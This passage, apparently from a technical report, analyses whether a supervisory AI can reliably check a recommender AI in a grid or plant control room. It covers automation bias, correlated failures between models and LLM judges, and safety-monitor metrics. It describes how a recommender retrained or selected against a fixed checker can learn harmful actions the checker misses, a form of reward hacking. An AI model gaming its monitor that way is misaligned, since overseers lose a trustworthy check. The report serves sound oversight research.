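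Three AIs led to better decisions than one on two of the three tasks. Accuracy on the income task rose from about 71% to 74%, for instance. Five AIs brought no further gain. But participants were much more likely to give up a correct first answer when three AIs were unanimously wrong. The table shows how often they did so when the AI, or most of the three AIs, gave the wrong answer:

| Task | One AI | Three AIs, split two to one | Three AIs, unanimous |
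|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 51% | 40% | 79% |
| Reoffending | 27% | 25% | 58% |
| Dating | 44% | 35% | 68% |

Unanimity also helped when the AIs were right. On the income task, people corrected 90% of their wrong first answers after unanimous good advice, but only 46% when the panel was split. So participants treated agreement as evidence. This is reasonable, but it was most harmful when all the AIs had made the same mistake.

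Tsuchiya and Baba didn't randomly assign which cases had unanimous AIs, so the cases that misled every AI may also have been unusually misleading for people. The differences between the last two columns are large enough that conformity probably explains part of them, but the exact size of its effect is uncertain.

Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that an agreeing second opinion did not make people follow the AI more than they did with no second opinion, and that when the AI was wrong, they followed it slightly less. Their participants saw one extra opinion instead of two and didn't have to commit to an answer first, so it is still unclear whether a "no problem found" from a single supervisory AI would make operators less careful. Neither study directly measured how carefully people checked the advice. The closest measure is decision time, which in Lu and colleagues' first experiment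 rose significantly with the medium- and low-agreement second opinions but not with the high-agreement ones. Tsuchiya and Baba recorded people's answers and confidence before and after the advice, which shows whether the advice changed their minds but not how much they had checked it.

In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the first AI was identical in every group, yet people followed it least when the second opinions disagreed with it most. Lu and colleagues suggest this may be because people use the overall level of agreement as a rough guide to the first AI's accuracy. If so, a supervisory AI with many false alarms could make control-room operators distrust a good recommender even when there is no warning.

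Unlike these panels, the control-room design has only two AIs, so any disagreement between them is an even split. In the five-AI groups, people's accuracy improved after they saw a four-to-one split but not after a three-to-two split. A warning without a reason may therefore leave the operator confused about whether to believe the recommender or the supervisory AI, which is another argument for giving a reason with each warning.

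### One AI adviser in a simulated control room

The control-room evidence comes from more relevant tasks, but it involves only one adviser. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI adviser on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde. Of the 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, 25 had the adviser and 23 did not. Each volunteer handled three faults, including a failing nitrogen supply that let the pressure in a tank drop. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) evidently analyses the same experiment, so the two papers don't count as independent confirmation.

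The preprint of *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a suggestion box that showed the likely cause of the fault and a shortened procedure, sometimes before any alarm had sounded. The operator pressed a button to acknowledge a suggestion, and the button blinked whenever the suggestion changed.

The adviser also used one model to check another. A model built from the plant's physics proposed a range for a control setting, such as 4–7 m³ of nitrogen an hour, and a learned agent proposed an exact value, such as 5.6. If the exact value fell outside the range, the adviser automatically withheld it and showed the operator only the range, without warning that the two models had disagreed.

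The volunteers with the adviser reacted and responded faster in two of the three scenarios. The evidence that the adviser reduced their workload is weaker than Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest in their abstract. On a standard questionnaire, the volunteers with the adviser reported less frustration, but their overall workload score did not differ significantly from that of the group without it. Their average heart rate was lower, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

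The main concern was *situation awareness*, which means knowing what state the plant is in and where it is heading. Both groups of volunteers rated their own awareness about the same, but the group with the adviser scored significantly lower when the researchers questioned them during the scenarios. Eye-tracking partly supports this result, because that group looked more at the suggestions and less at the full procedures. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that working through a full procedure takes longer but gives the operator a better understanding of the problem.

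There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Abbas and colleagues say in their abstract that the adviser increased awareness, but they report a decrease in their results and discussion. They also found that volunteers who faced more alarms tended to score higher on the questions, which is odd for a measure of awareness. The group with the adviser had fewer alarms, which may explain part of its lower score.

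The adviser helped least in the third and busiest scenario, in which a cooling problem set off a flood of alarms and the reactor was at risk of overheating. The groups did not differ significantly in speed. Abbas and colleagues report that the volunteers with the adviser were less accurate and felt a higher workload than in the previous scenario. These volunteers also took longer to act on its suggestions and opened more of the full procedures, partly to verify the advice. A second AI would add to the operator's reading at such a moment, so its report should be especially short when many alarms are active.

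An earlier experiment that Abbas and colleagues summarise showed similar benefits. In it, 32 graduate students used a support system for choosing the right procedure in an abnormal situation at a nuclear plant. The system reduced errors and decision time by 25% each, but the researchers didn't measure situation awareness.

The formaldehyde experiment can't show how operators respond to harmful recommendations. Abbas and colleagues treated the learned agent's suggestions as the best possible, so following them closely counted as good performance. An attentive volunteer and one who simply copied every number could have got the same score. The sessions were also too short to reveal any loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues refer to the "irony of automation", described by Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983, in which the more a system does, the less practice and awareness the operator has when it fails.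 They recommend training, rotating people between duties and deliberately preserving skills. In a control room, that could mean regular simulator shifts with both AIs switched off.

### What a trial of the complete design would need

None of these studies put operators in a control room with both a recommender and a supervisory AI. The crowd-work experiments used several advisers but didn't involve a plant, and the plant-simulator experiments used only one adviser. Judging from both, warnings will probably change what operators do, and false warnings will probably lead them to reject some sound recommendations. The experiments can't show how often a trained operator would correctly reject a harmful recommendation after a warning.

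A useful trial would compare operators who have only the recommender with operators who have both AIs. The researchers would insert harmful recommendations and make the supervisory AI miss some of them. If operators with both AIs caught fewer of those than operators with only the recommender, the difference would measure the automation bias that the second AI had added. The trial would also need enough false warnings about sound recommendations to measure how often operators reject sound recommendations after a false warning.

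Such a trial is difficult because realistic failures are rare. In the example with 20 harmful recommendations per 1,000 and 80% coverage, an operator would meet a harmful recommendation without a warning once in every 250 recommendations. The formaldehyde scenarios lasted 15–18 minutes each, far too short to test this. Researchers can make failures more common, as in the experiments with AIs that were wrong 25% or 30% of the time, but people who see an AI fail that often have good reason to stay alert. An operator who has seen 200 sound recommendations in a row may behave differently, so the trial would have to run for many shifts.

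## Why both AIs can be wrong together, and what reduces it

A checker AI can prevent harm only when the recommender is wrong, so its overall accuracy can be misleading. A checker that is right 97% of the time adds little if the recommender is also wrong in the other 3% of cases. When both AIs fail together, the cause is often something they share, such as a data feed, a simulator or a written specification. They can also fail together when they share nothing, because some situations are hard for any system.

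### One outdated breaker status

Like the faulty meter on line B, an outdated breaker status can mislead both AIs, even when every meter works. A breaker is the switch that connects a line to the grid, and the substation sends the control room a signal showing whether it is open or closed.

Suppose a repair crew has opened the breaker on a third line, C, which runs beside A and B. The signal got lost, so the control room's network model still has C in service. C carries almost no power while the busbar coupler is closed, so a reading of zero on its meter looks normal. The recommender again proposes opening the coupler, and both AIs calculate that the 34 MW leaving line A will divide between B and C:

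| | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switching | 216 MW (108%) | 174 MW (87%) | 0 MW |
| Afterwards, as both AIs calculate | 182 MW (91%) | 188 MW (94%) | 20 MW |
| Afterwards, in reality | 182 MW (91%) | 208 MW (104%) | 0 MW |

The supervisory AI reports that the action breaks no limit, the operator opens the coupler, and line B overloads.

A different kind of checker wouldn't necessarily have helped. Even with flawless physics, a digital twin from another company would still put B at 94%, because it would be solving the equations for the wrong network. A failure predictor's input data would show an ordinary evening with three lines in service. A language model would be given the same wrong status in its instructions. A rule requiring current evidence might also pass the proposal, since a breaker signal that updates only when the position changes can be hours old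 and still correct.

The countermeasure is information that doesn't depend on the lost signal, such as a second position sensor with its own wiring, the maintenance log or a call to the crew. If two sources disagree, the supervisory AI should report the disagreement instead of silently choosing one. Grid control rooms already use *state estimation*, which finds the network state that best fits many readings and can expose a wrong status. It would struggle with line C, because zero flow fits both an open breaker and an idle line.

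Separate sensors can still fail together if they share a power supply or if one technician miscalibrates both. They also don't protect against a bad wind forecast, or against a wrong line limit that both AIs take from the same table.

### The same intruder and the same simulator

An attacker who gets into the system that collects measurements can mislead both AIs. Zhang's controller usually became less certain when an attacker tampered with its inputs, but an attacker who knows the plant could choose values that look ordinary. A second sensor helps only if its readings travel over a network the attacker can't reach.

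The attacker may not need to tamper with the measurements. If both AIs run on one server, share an administrator account or take updates from one supplier, a single break-in could alter both. Separate servers, accounts and update channels make that harder, but they don't protect the operator's screen, where an intruder could hide a correct warning from the supervisory AI. The argument for this separation is based on engineering reasoning, since the studies of shared errors described below didn't include an attacker.

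A shared simulator causes a problem that is harder to notice. If the recommender was trained in a simulator that underestimates how much power line B will pick up, a digital twin built on the same simulator will make the same mistake. The NAMAC tests couldn't have revealed such a mistake, because the same simulator trained the networks and stood in for the reactor.

A second simulator with different equations, or a simple hand-written calculation, can expose an error in the first simulator before the operator acts. But two simulators often take their line ratings and equipment data from the same database, so they can share its errors. Comparing predictions with the real plant's behavior afterwards can expose errors even if both simulators are wrong, but only for conditions that have occurred at the plant.

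### Why separately built systems still fail together

Engineers rely on duplicates because if one pump wears out, a second is unlikely to wear out in the same hour. This reasoning doesn't automatically hold for design faults, which *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* addresses, according to its abstract. Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, and two separately written programs may contain similar ones.

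Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the consequences. Imagine all the systems that competent teams might build for a task. For a given case, let θ be the share of those systems that would fail. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their systems fail on that case is θ². Averaged over all cases,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

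E[θ] is the average failure rate, so E[θ]² would be the probability that both systems fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much harder some cases are than others. It is zero only if every case is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the probability that separately built systems fail together is higher than E[θ]².

Suppose that 95% of a grid's situations are routine, with θ = 0.01, and 5% are hard, with θ = 0.5. The calculation is

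average failure rate = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 3.45%

both fail, if independent = 3.45% × 3.45% = 0.12%

both fail, in fact = 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.5² = 1.26%

The two AIs fail together more than ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and 99% of these joint failures happen in the hard cases. When the recommender fails, the supervisory AI also fails about 37% of the time, so its coverage would be only 63%, although it is right on more than 96% of all cases. On a real grid, the hard cases would probably include storms and unusual combinations of outages, when the operator most needs a reliable check.

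Redundancy can still help despite this result. In the journal version of their work, Eckhardt and Lee also give a condition under which several versions are better than one.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to systems built by different methods. Each method has its own θ, because a case that is hard for one may be easy for another. For methods A and B,

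P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be negative, unlike the variance. Suppose a physics simulation also finds 5% of cases hard, but none of them are the ones that are hard for the recommender. Then 90% of cases are easy for both, and 10% are hard for exactly one:

both fail = 0.90 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.06%

That is half the figure for independent failures. So a checker with a somewhat higher failure rate may be better than the one with the lowest, if it does well on the cases that the recommender is more likely to get wrong. The theory can't identify which methods have different hard cases, though, and changing the method doesn't help with line C, where every method that relies on the wrong status fails.

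### Many programs from one specification

An experiment published in 1986 tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and did not talk to one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million more. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

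Supporters of the multi-version method objected to the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had examined only the hypothesis that the versions' failures are statistically independent. They said engineers should use multiple versions with care and account for dependent errors, but did not claim that the method is useless. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would have done little to prevent the shared ones.

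In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They gave the original specification to five coding systems running 23 models, and asked each combination for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 versions, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more versions failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

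Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. The same problem can arise in a control room. If the design document omits a lower summer limit for a buried cable, the recommender will aim for the wrong limit and the supervisory AI will approve the result. It would be sensible to have a second team write the supervisory AI's criteria from the original engineering documents, then go through both sets of criteria with operators. An error in the original documents would still affect both AIs.

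In the 2026 experiment, Ron and colleagues combined versions in threes and took a majority vote, which cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. By a rough calculation, the average would have fallen below one if the versions had failed independently. More than two thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures, so the benefit depended heavily on which versions were in the group.

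*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 224 programming problems with twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions. Inspecting the code by hand also showed that programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault.

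Control-room developers can use their method to test for shared weaknesses. If the recommender fails on F₁ of *T* stored scenarios and the supervisory AI fails on F₂, independent failures would overlap on about F₁ × F₂ / T scenarios. With 100 and 60 failures in 2,000 scenarios, the expected overlap is three. An overlap of thirty would be a clear sign of shared weaknesses. Nogueira and colleagues analyse ordinary tests and edge cases separately, so that a few very hard tests don't account for the whole result.

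Such a test can reveal dependence, but it can't prove that joint failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes this point about programs that must almost never fail. To show with 95% confidence that both AIs fail together less than once in a million recommendations, a control room would need about three million recommendations without a joint failure, which would take more than 28 years at one every five minutes.

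### Language models from different companies

Two language models may make the same mistakes because their developers train them on overlapping text and with similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

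Using models from different vendors helped only a little. Sharing a vendor added about 7 percentage points to two models' agreement on one leaderboard and 2 on the other. The more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, since good models will all choose the correct answer and be marked wrong where the key is wrong.

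Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because accurate models often agree even when their errors are unrelated. If we count only whether each answer is right or wrong, two such models with 90% accuracy agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 94%, their similarity is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly. On this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

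Goel and colleagues also tested models as judges, which is closer to the job of a supervisory AI. Nine judges marked written answers from other models without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after a correction for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

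Studies from 2026 put numbers on panels of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as correct. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. For *k* judges with average correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

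effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For the nine judges, it is about 2.2. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, which is better than the panel's overall score but far below the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of older models from three companies on 568 questions. That figure is harder to interpret because the error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, so an event nobody could have foreseen gives every sensible forecaster a similar error.

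*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) has the most relevant measurements for choosing a checker. The study tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on 400 pairs of answers, asking them to pick the better answer in each pair. The three models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Across all six leading models in the study, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models from Google (0.40). The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download, was only 0.07.

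These averages give a rough idea of how one model would do as a checker of another. If the recommender is wrong with probability p₁ and the checker with probability p₂, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

With a recommender that is right 92% of the time, the formula gives:

| Checker | Accuracy | Error correlation | Coverage | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model from another company | 92% | 0.56 | 40% | 3.5% |
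| Small open-weight model | 66% | 0.07 | 55% | 33% |
| Equally accurate model with independent errors (hypothetical) | 92% | 0 | 92% | 8% |

The small model would catch more of the recommender's mistakes than the leading model would, but it would also object to a third of the sound recommendations, so an operator would soon start ignoring its objections. Low correlation alone therefore doesn't make a model a good checker. Hossain and colleagues found something similar with panels. Adding five small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models from different companies on their own.

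The correlation of 0.56 may be somewhat too high. When models are right 92% of the time, a few wrong labels in the test set could account for many of their shared "errors". Hossain and colleagues showed that random label errors hardly changed the correlation for the small models. But those models make far more real mistakes, so the result is less reassuring for the leading models.

### A different kind of judge, or a measured difference

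A checker that works differently from the first AI might make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this by comparing three language-model judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The comparison covered about 5,000 judgments of essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

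Pairing a decision model with a language model helped very little. In the cases where one decision model, Jev, was wrong and most confident, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50% expected if the models' errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Larger language models repeated the errors too. Sending uncertain cases from a decision model to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

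One reason may be that the judges are more alike than their outputs suggest. The Decider is a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, with further training, so it may have kept what it learned from the same kinds of text as the other judges. The human raters may also have followed unwritten conventions that none of the judges had learned. The result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from a checker that didn't learn from text, such as a power-flow calculation.

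In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict which models would fail together. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better each pair's answers compressed together than apart. Answers that share more patterns compress better together. After corrections for word meaning and ability, pairs with fewer common patterns shared fewer failures on all ten benchmarks, but the relationship was weak (average rank correlation −0.22). The chance-corrected rate of shared failure was 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar fifth, which is still above chance. A developer could use this measure to shortlist checkers, but would still need to test them on plant scenarios.

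All these measurements come from text tasks, so the figures may not carry over to control-room decisions. But they give good reason to doubt that a second language model's approval is independent just because the model comes from another company. Approval from a second call to the recommender's own model, as in *OperAItor*, is likely to be even less independent.

### A checker that reads the recommender's explanation

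Two AIs with different weaknesses can still fail together if one's output influences the other's judgment. If the recommender's explanation identifies the wrong fault, a language model that reads it may accept that diagnosis, even if it would have found the right one on its own.

A checker may also accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they mark wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistakes. A supervisory AI that would also have opened the coupler is unlikely to object to a proposal to open it.

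One countermeasure is to ask for the verdict in two stages. The supervisory AI first gets only the proposed action and the measurements, and records its own diagnosis and verdict. It then reads the recommender's explanation and may revise either one. The operator should see any change from "reject" to "accept", because the explanation might have added useful information or might only have been persuasive.

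The first stage will probably produce some extra false alarms, such as when the explanation mentions a maintenance job that the measurements don't show. Two-stage review also doesn't reduce mistakes that both models would make without the explanation. The judge studies support the concern about similar models, but they didn't test whether withholding the explanation improves the check.

### A recommender tuned until it passes

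Even if the two AIs are quite different when installed, developers can later introduce a common-cause failure by retraining the recommender on proposals that the supervisory AI accepted, or by choosing among new versions by their pass rate. Either practice pushes the recommender toward actions that pass the check, including harmful ones that the check misses, so coverage falls even though the supervisory AI hasn't changed.

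Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a simple form of this, in which a system generates *K* candidates and selects the one with the highest score. As with NAMAC's choice among 245 predictions, the winner tends to be a candidate whose score is too high. If large scoring errors are no more common than in a bell curve with variance *v*, then

average overstatement ≤ √(2v ln K)

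For example, suppose a digital twin predicts safety margins with a typical error of 2 percentage points. If the recommender picks the action with the best predicted margin out of 10, the prediction overstates that action's margin by at most 4.3 points on average. With 1,000 actions, the limit rises to 7.4 points, so an action with a predicted margin of 5% could cause an overload.

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the error, but only the part that they don't share. With *J* judges whose individual errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ,

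variance of the average = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Two independent judges would halve the variance. With the correlation of 0.56 measured between leading models, a second judge removes only 22% of it.

Comparing the judges' scores can't reveal the error they share. If every judge rates an action 10 points too high, the scores are the same as if the action were really 10 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that developers need an outside reference, such as a measured result or an exact calculation. In a control room, agreement between the recommender and the supervisory AI therefore can't show that tuning has done no damage. Someone has to compare accepted proposals with what happened on the plant, or with a simulator that wasn't used in the tuning.

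The paper's experiment with real models gives modest support for using several judges. With 32 candidate answers to school mathematics problems, a panel of five judges selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and overstated quality less. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the result may not apply to a capable recommender. A statistical guarantee also requires a lot of data. The paper's method for certifying a limit on the error would have needed about 100,000 pairs of answers to give a useful figure, but only 80 were available.

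The simplest protection is to keep the installed supervisory AI out of the recommender's training and use a different checker during development. This helps only to the extent that the two checkers miss different errors. After each update, developers should also remeasure what share of the new version's harmful recommendations the supervisory AI catches.

### Comparing the remedies

Nuclear engineers, who have dealt with common-cause failure in instruments and control systems for decades, commonly distinguish six kinds of diversity. Applied to the two AIs, they look like this:

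| Kind of diversity | Example in the control room | Main protection | What the AIs may still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | The supervisory AI has its own sensors and data link | Wrong readings and breaker statuses | Forecasts and equipment limits |
| Functional | It checks voltage as well as line loading | Harm that one quantity doesn't show | The network model |
| Design | A physics simulation checks a learned recommender | Mistakes learned from training data | Measurements and equipment data |
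| Software | It uses another model family or separately written code | Programming faults and a few learned errors | Training text and specification |
| Equipment | It runs on other hardware from another supplier | Hardware faults and some intrusions | Software and incoming data |
| Human | Different teams build, test and update the two AIs | Misunderstandings within one team | The documents that both teams use |

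Separate sensors are the priority where one reading can decide the verdict, because none of the other measures would have revealed that line C was out of service. Instead of duplicating every sensor, a developer can look for the few readings and breaker statuses that, if wrong, would make a harmful action look safe, and add a second source for those.

When the recommender is a language model or another learned system, a physics-based check is probably the least likely to fail on the same cases, because it applies equations instead of patterns from training. The experimental support for this is still indirect. *OperAItor* used a simulation that was a perfect copy of the plant, so its results don't show how often an imperfect simulation and a learned recommender would fail on the same case.

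A second AI from a different model family is easy to buy, but the evidence that it reduces shared errors is mixed. It clearly helped in the programming experiments, where programs written by the same model failed together most often. Among the leading judges, choosing one from a different company made no measurable difference. Using a different model family is reasonable alongside a physics-based check, but it is a poor replacement for that check.

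Separate teams can catch a misreading of the specification, but the 1986 students also worked separately and still made the same mistakes. Separate update schedules have a more practical benefit because they let the team test changes to a shared software library. When a supplier changes the library, the team can update one AI and compare it with the other on stored scenarios before updating the second. This will not catch a fault that was already in the library.

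Diversity also makes the two AIs disagree more often when nothing is wrong. Two good meters may differ by 2%, and two sound simulations may put line B on opposite sides of its limit. Developers need to set a tolerance for such discrepancies, and a wide tolerance will hide some real errors. The most useful differences between the AIs are those that expose mistakes the recommender makes.

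## How much protection the second AI adds

A supervisory AI adds protection only if it changes what the operator does, even if it rarely repeats the recommender's mistakes. Flagging a harmful recommendation that the operator would have rejected anyway makes the plant no safer, and automation bias can make it less safe than with one AI. Measuring the protection therefore requires comparing how the whole control room performs with and without the supervisory AI.

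### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for a monitor that watches a machine-learning model. In slightly simplified form, they are

safety gain = harm without the monitor − harm with it

residual hazard = harm with the monitor − harm if the model made no mistakes

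availability cost = useful work without the monitor − useful work with it

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the harm the model's mistakes would cause with no monitor. In a control room, harm could be the number of harmful recommendations the operator accepts, and useful work the number of sound ones the operator accepts in time.

Detection accuracy measures none of these, because it leaves out what happens after the alarm. Guerin and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. A monitor stops the car when the camera image looks faulty or when the pedestrian detector's output is inconsistent from one frame to the next. They ran one scenario 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, sun glare and noise. Their figures imply that, frame by frame, the monitor caught about 76% of the detector's errors and raised a false alarm on about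 9% of the other frames. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and it cut the car's availability by 80%. Each stop ended the run, so an early false alarm eliminated all the driving that would have followed.

A false alarm can also do harm directly. In another test by Guerin and colleagues, a drone had to make an emergency landing, and a monitor rejected candidate landing zones that seemed to contain a road or a building. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they scored it on detecting unsafe zones, but only about a third when they scored it on where the drone landed, because rejecting a safe zone sometimes left the drone with no better place to land. Likewise, a power line stays overloaded if a false warning leads the operator to reject a sound switching action.

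### Following 20 harmful recommendations through the control room

As an invented example, suppose the recommender makes 20 harmful recommendations, and an operator without a second AI stops half of them, so 10 get through. With a supervisory AI, the operator accepts only 10% of the harmful recommendations it flags, but 80% of those it doesn't flag, because the lack of a warning reassures the operator.

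| | Flagged | Accepted despite the warning | Not flagged | Accepted without a warning | Total that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second AI | – | – | – | – | 10 |
| 80% coverage | 16 | 1.6 | 4 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 40% coverage | 8 | 0.8 | 12 | 9.6 | 10.4 |

With 80% coverage, the second AI cuts the harm by about half, a safety gain of 5.2. In the 40% row, half of the harmful recommendations share a cause that the second AI can't detect, such as the outdated breaker status on line C. It still flags eight of the other ten, but the control room is slightly worse off than with no second AI. The number of harmful recommendations that get through falls from 5 to 2.4 among the ten that the AI can assess, but the lack of a flag raises it from 5 to 8 among the ten that it can't.

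Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, use the same kind of calculation for doctors who read breast X-rays with a computer aid. If *c* is the coverage, *w* the share of harmful recommendations that the operator accepts despite a warning, and *s* the share that they accept after silence, then

share that gets through = cw + (1 − c)s

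If *u* is the share that gets through without a second AI, the two arrangements are equally safe when

c = (s − u) / (s − w)

Here that is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.1), or about 43%. Below that coverage, the second AI does more harm through its silence than it prevents through its warnings. The break-even point depends heavily on the operator:

| Change to the example | No second AI | 80% coverage | 40% coverage | Break-even coverage |
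|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4.8 | 10.4 | 43% |
| Operator accepts 60% after silence | 10 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 20% |
| Silence has no effect (50%) | 10 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 0% |
| Operator accepts 40% despite a warning | 10 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 75% |
| Operator alone stops 75% | 5 | 4.8 | 10.4 | 79% |

If the checker's silence doesn't reassure the operator, even a poor checker helps a little. If frequent false alarms have taught the operator to ignore warnings, a checker with 80% coverage is hardly worth having. The last row perhaps understates the benefit, since an operator who is that good alone would probably also be less easily reassured by the checker's silence. Still, it shows that a second AI adds less protection in a control room whose operators already catch most bad advice.

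Nobody has measured *s* for control-room operators with two AIs. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, caution that blaming "over-reliance" when an operator misses a danger because no alarm came can misrepresent what happened. In the crowd-work experiments, unanimous advice from three AIs was very persuasive, but a second opinion that agreed with the first AI didn't make people follow it more. *s* could therefore be anywhere from the unaided rate to above 80%.

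### Where better coverage helps most

Higher coverage can't prevent harm from recommendations that operators accept despite a warning. With *w* at 10%, two of the 20 harmful recommendations would get through even if the supervisory AI flagged them all. Lowering that number would take clearer reasons, better training or more time to decide.

Averages can also mislead developers about what to improve. In an illustrative calculation by Strigini and colleagues, 90% of cancers are easy to spot and 10% are difficult. The computer aid misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones, and the doctor and the aid together miss 18.9% overall. Making the aid ten times less likely to miss easy cancers lowers the overall miss rate only to 18.7%, because the doctor does nearly as well on them alone. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. For a supervisory AI, the equivalent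 is catching more of the harmful recommendations that operators seldom catch on their own.

False warnings reduce the safety gain too. Suppose the supervisory AI in the original example also leads the operator to reject 25 more sound recommendations, and one in ten of those rejections leaves the plant in a worse state. That adds 2.5 harmful outcomes, nearly half of the 5.2 that the supervisory AI prevented. The other rejections count towards the loss of availability, as does the time the operator spends checking. Reassurance can help here, because an operator who trusts the supervisory AI's silence may accept some sound recommendations they would otherwise have rejected.

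### A safer driver and a less safe car

The coverage in these calculations applies to only one recommender. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested what happens when the supervised system improves but the monitor stays the same. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions during training. The monitor used conventional code and a laser scanner, which the neural network didn't have, and braked when it detected an imminent collision.

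Each version drove 2,400 trips, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. A trip ended at the destination or at the first crash. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the recorded driving with the monitor switched on and let it brake during the last two seconds before each crash. This showed how many of the same crashes it could prevent. The table compares the second version of the driver with the fifth, in crashes per kilometre:

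| Traffic | Driver alone | Monitor's coverage | Driver with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

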